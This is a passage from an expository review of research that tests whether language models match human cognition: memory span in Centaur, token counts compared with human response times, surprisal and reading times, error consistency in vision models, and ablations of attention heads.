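Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with specialised models on familiar experiments, and Centaur did better in all but one. Centaur still did better when they made moderate changes to the tasks, such as replacing the spaceships in the story with magic carpets. This is good evidence that Centaur can predict choices outside its exact training data.

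In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that Binz's team hadn't tested Centaur severely and that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Peters (2025) summarises their digit span results in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18*. Centaur predicted people's responses better than a specialised model did on lists of the lengths used in the original experiments. But it could repeat lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and when it failed, it lost the whole list, whereas people usually remember part of it.

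Centaur could sometimes recall 256 digits, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story from Science (2025). Bowers also said the model could be prompted to respond in one millisecond, far faster than any person.

A model can predict people's answers well on short lists and still have a superhuman memory span. Suppose people recall 90% of the digits correctly on the lists in an experiment. A program that copies each list perfectly will agree with them on 90% of the digits, even though it has no memory limit. Longer lists would reveal the difference, because people would make more mistakes on them.

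Bowers and colleagues also told Centaur to have a perfect memory in some of their tests. Although Centaur was following the instruction, a model of human memory should still forget, because people can't increase their span to 256 digits by being told to. The lack of lists that long in the training data is not a good defence either, because a theory with a limit of about seven digits predicts failure at 256 without an experiment at that length.

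Researchers at Zhejiang University changed the instructions more drastically, in one test replacing the task description with an instruction to choose option A. A participant who understood this would have chosen A every time, but Centaur kept giving answers that suited the original task. The researchers concluded that it had probably overfitted its training data, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*.

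*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar possibility. Participants' earlier choices often contain clues to their later ones. If someone has pressed the same button five times in a row, a model could predict a sixth press without understanding what the button does. In their 2026 LAPITHS analysis, Da Pelo and colleagues likewise found that models without Centaur's training could predict people about as well as Centaur on the two-step task.

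Whether these findings matter depends on how researchers want to use Centaur. Binz told Science that they could try out experiments on it before recruiting people, or use it to develop new theories. The first use requires Centaur to generate realistic behaviour by itself, not only to predict a real participant's next choice from their record. Musslick (2025) tested it for this use and concluded that it was a step forward in prediction but not yet a reliable simulator. An experimenter who used Centaur to plan a memory study might choose lists that no participant could repeat.

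The second use looks more promising. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain how people chose between two rated options, and turned its explanation into a simple formal model. They then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the formal model hadn't, and used them to write an improved model that predicted people as well as Centaur did and that a psychologist could understand. For this to work, Centaur's predictions only had to reveal something predictable that the simpler model was missing, even if Centaur didn't share a human mechanism.

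This partly answers Bowers and colleagues' objection that successful prediction isn't explanation, because a model that predicts well can help researchers find an explanation. It doesn't answer their objection about memory. Binz's team would need to build or train a limit on memory span into Centaur before anyone could treat it as a model of short-term memory.

### Making a model forget

Wang and colleagues treat the human memory span as a design goal because they want language models to stand in for people. For example, a company could test a teaching assistant on simulated students, but a simulated student that remembered everything would make every lesson look effective.

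They began by giving their ten memory tasks to 50 people, who had an average digit span of 6.88. To compare people with a model, they used the distance between the two distributions of scores:

$$\text{Human-likeness} = 1 - \int \left|F_{\text{people}}(t) - F_{\text{model}}(t)\right| dt$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of scores at or below $t$, after rescaling so that the possible scores run from 0 to 1. The result is 1 if the two distributions are identical. When a model always gets the maximum score, the distance is just the gap between that maximum and the human average. With a maximum of 20 digits and a minimum of 0, the human-likeness of a perfect model is:

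$$1 - \frac{20 - 6.88}{20} \approx 0.34$$

The researchers first tried to make the models' memory spans more human-like through prompting. Telling the models to act like a human participant had no effect on their digit spans, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few. GPT-5.4 became more human-like on digit span when its instructions included five real participants' results from that test, but not when they included results from a word-recognition test. It seems to have imitated the results it was given rather than inferring a general limit on memory.

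Restricting what the model could keep worked better. The model read the material and wrote notes in a memory with four entries, a number taken from Cowan's estimate of the human limit. It then had to answer from the notes alone. This raised the human-likeness of one small model's digit span by 0.61, which would bring it from about 0.34 to 0.95.

That score is close to a perfect match, but it isn't good evidence that the model now remembers digits as people do. Each of the four entries can contain any kind of summary, so the model could write the whole list in one of them. The limit of four came from a human estimate and the resulting span was near the human value, but the model may have reached that span in a quite different way from people.

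The mistakes support this suspicion. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for models with the four-entry memory and 56% for models that had only been reminded of human limits. The models with the four-entry memory often left off the end of a list. The reminded models tended to repeat a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Of their incorrect answers, 87% had the right length, compared with 55% of people's.

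A simulated student may still be useful if its memory only approximately matches a person's. Wang and colleagues wrote ten fictional biographies in four versions each, some with repeated facts and others with distracting details, and tested how well 100 people remembered them. They then asked language models which of two texts people would remember better. Llama 3 8B chose correctly about 65% of the time with the four-entry memory and about 47% with ordinary instructions, where guessing would give 50%. Other models improved less consistently. A teacher could use such predictions to choose between drafts, but at 65% accuracy it would often be worth asking a few students too.

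### Which matches lasted

No match with a specific human number held when conditions changed substantially. GPT-3.5's limit of three on n-back didn't carry over to GPT-4. The 2024 models performed similarly to people, but the similarity disappeared in stronger tests and later models. Centaur made good predictions for short lists of digits but not for long ones. The four-entry memory produced a human-like average, but with errors that people rarely make.

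Two broader patterns held up better. Several kinds of model, from tiny transformers to Llama 3.1 70B, did worse as *n* rose, and the 2024 models were worse at reversing a list of digits than at repeating it. People show both patterns too, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because extra steps make a task harder for many kinds of system. The size of the reversal effect is more informative. Unlike people, the models lost more than half their digit span when they had to reverse the list.

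## Response times and error patterns as stronger tests

A designer can give a system a memory span of seven by setting one parameter. Matching people's performance across many conditions is harder, because a system with a different mechanism could differ from people in any of them. If people solve eight problems at eight different speeds, there are 40,320 possible orders from fastest to slowest. A system whose speeds were unrelated to people's would be very unlikely to produce the same order.

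Rival mechanisms usually share some predictions. Almost any method of addition takes longer with three numbers than with two, so a system can show this difference without adding the way people do. Testing more conditions helps only if the rival mechanisms predict different results in them. Sternberg's serial search and the parallel search that mimics it predict the same response times for every list length, so testing more lengths cannot distinguish them.

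### What counts as a response time

A person's response time is the number of seconds between the question and the answer. For a language model, researchers can choose among at least three measures of response time.

*Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports median response times for six systems on surgery exam questions, from 0.1 seconds for Gemini-Flash to 3.1 seconds for Gemini-Pro. Most people would need longer just to read the question. These are clock times, which depend partly on hardware, so they reveal little about mechanism.

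The second measure is the number of tokens a model generates. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this text doesn't depend on the hardware, but it varies with the model's habits, such as restating every question before starting work.

The third is depth, which researchers can measure by looking for the layer at which a model's prediction settles. A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, so if it answers in one word, it does about as much computing for a hard question as for an easy one of the same length. Hu and Wang (2026) suggest in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that layer depth may capture effort better than token counts, but they use token counts because most existing research does.

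### Token counts and human response times

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, seven kinds of problem, then compared people's response times with the model's token counts. Within each kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. Across the seven kinds, the correlation between average response time and average token count was 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and the model, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids were the most.

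The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only seven points and has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to just under 1. Most step-by-step solvers would also need more steps for a grid puzzle than for a sum. The lower correlation of 0.57 is better evidence because it comes from problems of the same kind.

A model is unlikely to have copied these results, since people rarely write down how long a problem took them. It could have learned that people write longer solutions to harder problems. But Hu and Wang describe evidence that imitation is not the whole explanation. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's written steps, the smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original models.

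Critics replied in three letters, which Hu and Wang summarise. Vankov and colleagues found that changing the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about problems as simple as 2 + 2, so Vankov and colleagues suspected that token counts reflect a learned habit. Yueqing Hu argued that the written steps may not represent the computation that produces the answer. Marin Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel further, but that doesn't show that they move in the same way.

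De Varda and colleagues replied that people and models both spend more effort where a problem demands it, and that they were not claiming the two use the same algorithm. This defence is reasonable, but it means giving up the strongest claim the finding might have supported, that models work through problems as people do.

Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human times barely changed, which they take as evidence against a coincidence. But the effort setting also had little effect on the number of tokens, and almost none in arithmetic, so the correlations were unlikely to change much.

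Their arithmetic results are more informative. Token counts rose with difficulty in 47 of 48 comparisons, such as sums with and without carrying. Carrying reliably slowed people when problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model showed a similar difference. There is no obvious reason why a system that simply wrote more whenever a problem looked long would show this difference. Still, a significant effect in one format and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

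Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems whose difficulty is harder to judge from their form. In each, 120 people and eight models had to choose the better explanation for two events. In one problem, Alec is working at a renaissance fair, and later the performers pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

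After Arthur controlled for text length, the correlations between token counts and human response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. The eighth model, DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, still reached 0.20. This was not reliably lower than R1's 0.33, so it is unclear how much of the match depends on reasoning training. The match also extends to matters of judgement. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that three leading models wrote more about the moderation decisions that took people longer.

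### Why better language models predict readers less well

Models that write nothing before answering can also predict human times. People read unexpected words more slowly, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*:

$$S = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the probability is one in 1,000. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared 13 models from two families and found that surprisal from the models that predicted text better was worse at predicting reading times. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names and overestimated the time for words such as modal verbs and conjunctions.

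Later work mostly attributes the effect to rare words. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) found that it was strongest for the least frequent words, which larger models predict too accurately. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) notes earlier findings that a model's fit to reading times improves until it has trained on about two billion words, then gets worse. Reading that much would take a person more than 180 years at 250 words a minute for two hours a day. The models that fit best resemble much simpler programs that predict each word from counts of short word sequences.

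Researchers can improve the fit by flattening a model's probabilities, for example by turning 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) reports improvements of up to 89% in its measure of fit. But the amount of flattening is another adjustable parameter, and the researchers question in their subtitle whether the fit improves for the "right reasons".

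*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding from reading speed to brain scans. It also reviews work on sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "the horse raced past the barn fell". Surprisal correctly predicts that people will slow down on these sentences but consistently underestimates how much, so an evaluator who checked only the direction of the effect would have recorded a match.

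*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, notes that these findings cast doubt on using ever larger models to represent human readers. Models passed human performance at predicting text long ago, but explaining how people read requires matching human performance rather than exceeding it, and the larger models have moved further from a match.

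### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

*Error consistency* measures how often two observers, human or machine, are right or wrong together, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

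The measure, known as Cohen's kappa, compares this with the agreement that researchers observe:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the two observers agree on 90% of items, kappa is 0.22 divided by 0.32, or about 0.69. If they agree on 68%, kappa is zero. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as a rate of copying. When the two observers are equally accurate, they would get a kappa of 0.69 if the second copied 69% of the first's results and produced the rest independently.

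Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. A model that is right 95% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time can agree on at most 85% of items, which limits kappa to about 0.35. A superhuman model may therefore look unlike people partly because it makes fewer mistakes.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied the measure to 16 image networks and ten people. Both recognised ordinary photographs about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare, so the researchers also used harder images: line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But on the line drawings and the mixed images, the consistency between people and networks was close to zero, even for a network that others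 had called the best current model of the brain's object-recognition pathway.

Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They are not sufficient because weakly equivalent systems make the same errors by different procedures. But a shared strategy does not always produce consistent errors. Two pupils who both use long multiplication and make occasional random slips will have a kappa near zero. Researchers therefore need to know how consistent people are with one another before they interpret a machine's low score.

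Newer models have come closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models trained on web-scale data. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision and multimodal models on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with one another. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of the human level. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent.

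Four successes out of 45 may be partly due to luck. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, a 95% interval for kappa between two observers can be about 0.2 wide. They find that the overall gap between people and the machines they examined is probably real, but that many reported differences between models are not significant. Human-like responses on one of Athreya and Malladi's tasks also did not reliably predict human-like responses on the others, which included grouping colours and choosing the odd object out of three.

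### The dispute over vision models

In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues challenged the common claim that deep neural networks were the best models of human vision. Supporters had pointed out that the networks classified photographs accurately and predicted people's errors and brain activity better than other models. Bowers and colleagues objected that collections of photographs don't reveal which features produce these predictions. A cat's shape and fur nearly always appear together, so a network that relies on fur may predict the responses of people who rely on shape.

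Geirhos and others used an experiment to separate the effects of shape and texture. People shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin usually called it a cat, while standard networks often called it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues later argued that the networks explained almost none of the results of psychologists' controlled experiments, and that researchers should judge the networks by those experiments.

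James DiCarlo and colleagues replied that the critics had no better model. They preferred to add more comparisons with people to a shared set of benchmarks that anyone could use to test a model. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of one network refutes only that network. In response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks would be important in future theories of vision, but still thought many claims of similarity were unjustified.

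The replies are right that a failed network doesn't discredit the whole approach, but by the same reasoning each successful network is evidence only for itself. The two sides' proposals are also compatible, because a shared benchmark can include controlled experiments.

In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues devised a different test, which checks whether a network discards the same information as people. They started with a natural image or sound and generated another that produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of the network. Such pairs are called *model metamers*, after colours that look identical but are made of physically different light. If the network discarded the same information as people, then people should have recognised the same thing in both. Metamers from the late stages were often completely unrecognisable to people.

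Like people, other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers, so each network was ignoring some details that the others used. Changes to training made the metamers easier for people to recognise but didn't remove the difference between people and networks. Measuring error consistency on ordinary images would not have exposed this difference, because such images almost never contain the combinations of features that the test generates. The networks in the study are now old, and researchers would need to repeat the study on current models.

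### Changing the component behind a number

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for the component that produces a human-like effect, alter that component, and check whether the effect changes as a theory of human behaviour predicts.

Some studies complete only the first part. When people recall a list, remembering one word tends to bring back its neighbour. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) found a similar tendency in transformers and linked it to *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what came next. Removing these heads, about 5% of the total, eliminated the effect. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), removing 50 induction heads from a Llama model reduced its probability of recalling the next item from 0.98 to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads.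 The heads are important for the effect in these models, but these results don't distinguish between theories of why people show it.

Even this kind of evidence depends on technical choices. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of switching off an attention head on a copying task. The two methods' estimated effects were almost uncorrelated, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper recommends comparing the chosen heads with random ones from the same layers and checking the result on new data.

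*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tests a theory of why people do worse at n-back as *n* increases. In this task, people and many models tend to accept *lures*, which are matching letters in the wrong position. In a 2-back test with the letters R, T, K, R, the first R is a lure. The correct answer to the last R is "no match", because the letter two steps back was T. At 2-back, the 15 models typically accepted 79% of lures next to the correct position, but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

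Gong and Zhang's earlier work on small transformers suggested that models make errors because their attention is too dispersed to find the right letter. Psychologists' interference theories suggest instead that the right item is available but others compete with it. Attention had in fact reached the correct letter on most of the matches that the models missed. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could also distinguish lures from real matches almost perfectly, although the models' answers barely distinguished them.

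Gong then changed the models. The table shows the median effect of each change on *d′*, which measures how well a model distinguishes matches from other letters.

| Change to the model | Median change in *d′* |
|---|---|
| Disable the ten most important attention heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads from the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half the identity of the competing letters | +0.60 |
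| Remove a random set of features of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the identity of the correct letter | −1.54 |

Removing the competing letters helped far more than sharpening attention in 42 of 43 combinations of model and difficulty, which suggests that dispersed attention was not the main problem. Removing them mainly reduced false alarms, as the interference theory predicts. With those letters removed, the largest model did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back.

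This is much stronger evidence than GPT-3.5's limit of three, because the two theories predicted different results and one of them failed. It still doesn't show that people and models share an algorithm, since different procedures can suffer from interference. Gong also changed only the models, and nobody can delete half the identity of a letter from a person's memory. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Leading models of 2026 score almost perfectly on ordinary n-back tests, so they may not show the human-like effect at all.

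Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used interventions to study everyday reasoning in 142 people and 46 models. In one problem, coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants have to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People chose "colder" 79% of the time. When the problem was changed to use stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did, although the stew was also on the table. The models were sensitive to similar changes.

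The researchers identified some heads that responded to such details and others that responded to abstract relations, like the difference between north and south. Removing the heads that responded to details quickly weakened the match with human answers. Removing the heads that responded to abstract relations weakened it less than removing random heads did. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

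Their evidence about mechanisms is better for the models than for people, whom they could study only through behaviour. Removing the detail-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the lost resemblance to people may reflect general damage. The two most accurate models they highlight, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, compared with 71% for people, and matched human answers less closely. An explanation of the smaller model they examined in most detail may not apply to these two models.

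### From a single match to agreement under intervention

The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest, though failing an early one doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

1. *A single matching number* excludes only mechanisms that couldn't have produced that number. The match could still come from a designer's choice, imitation or chance.
2. *A match on a new task*, with human results that nobody had collected when the developer trained the model, excludes copying the number from a published study.
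3. *The same pattern across conditions* excludes systems that someone has adjusted to fit one value. The sizes of the effects have to match as well as their directions, and rival mechanisms have to predict different patterns.
4. *The same response times and errors on individual items* exclude systems that resemble people only on average. The standard is how closely people match one another.
5. *The same responses to specially designed stimuli*, such as a cat with elephant skin or a model metamer, exclude systems that rely on a different cue which usually accompanies the human one.
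6. *A component whose removal eliminates the effect* excludes explanations in which that component plays no part, provided that removing comparable components does much less.
7. *Agreement under intervention* excludes a rival theory of the model, if changing the component moves the number as the human theory predicts and the rival predicts something else. To extend the conclusion to people, researchers also need a comparable change in a human experiment, such as replacing the lures in an n-back test with unrelated letters, and the human results have to move in the same way.
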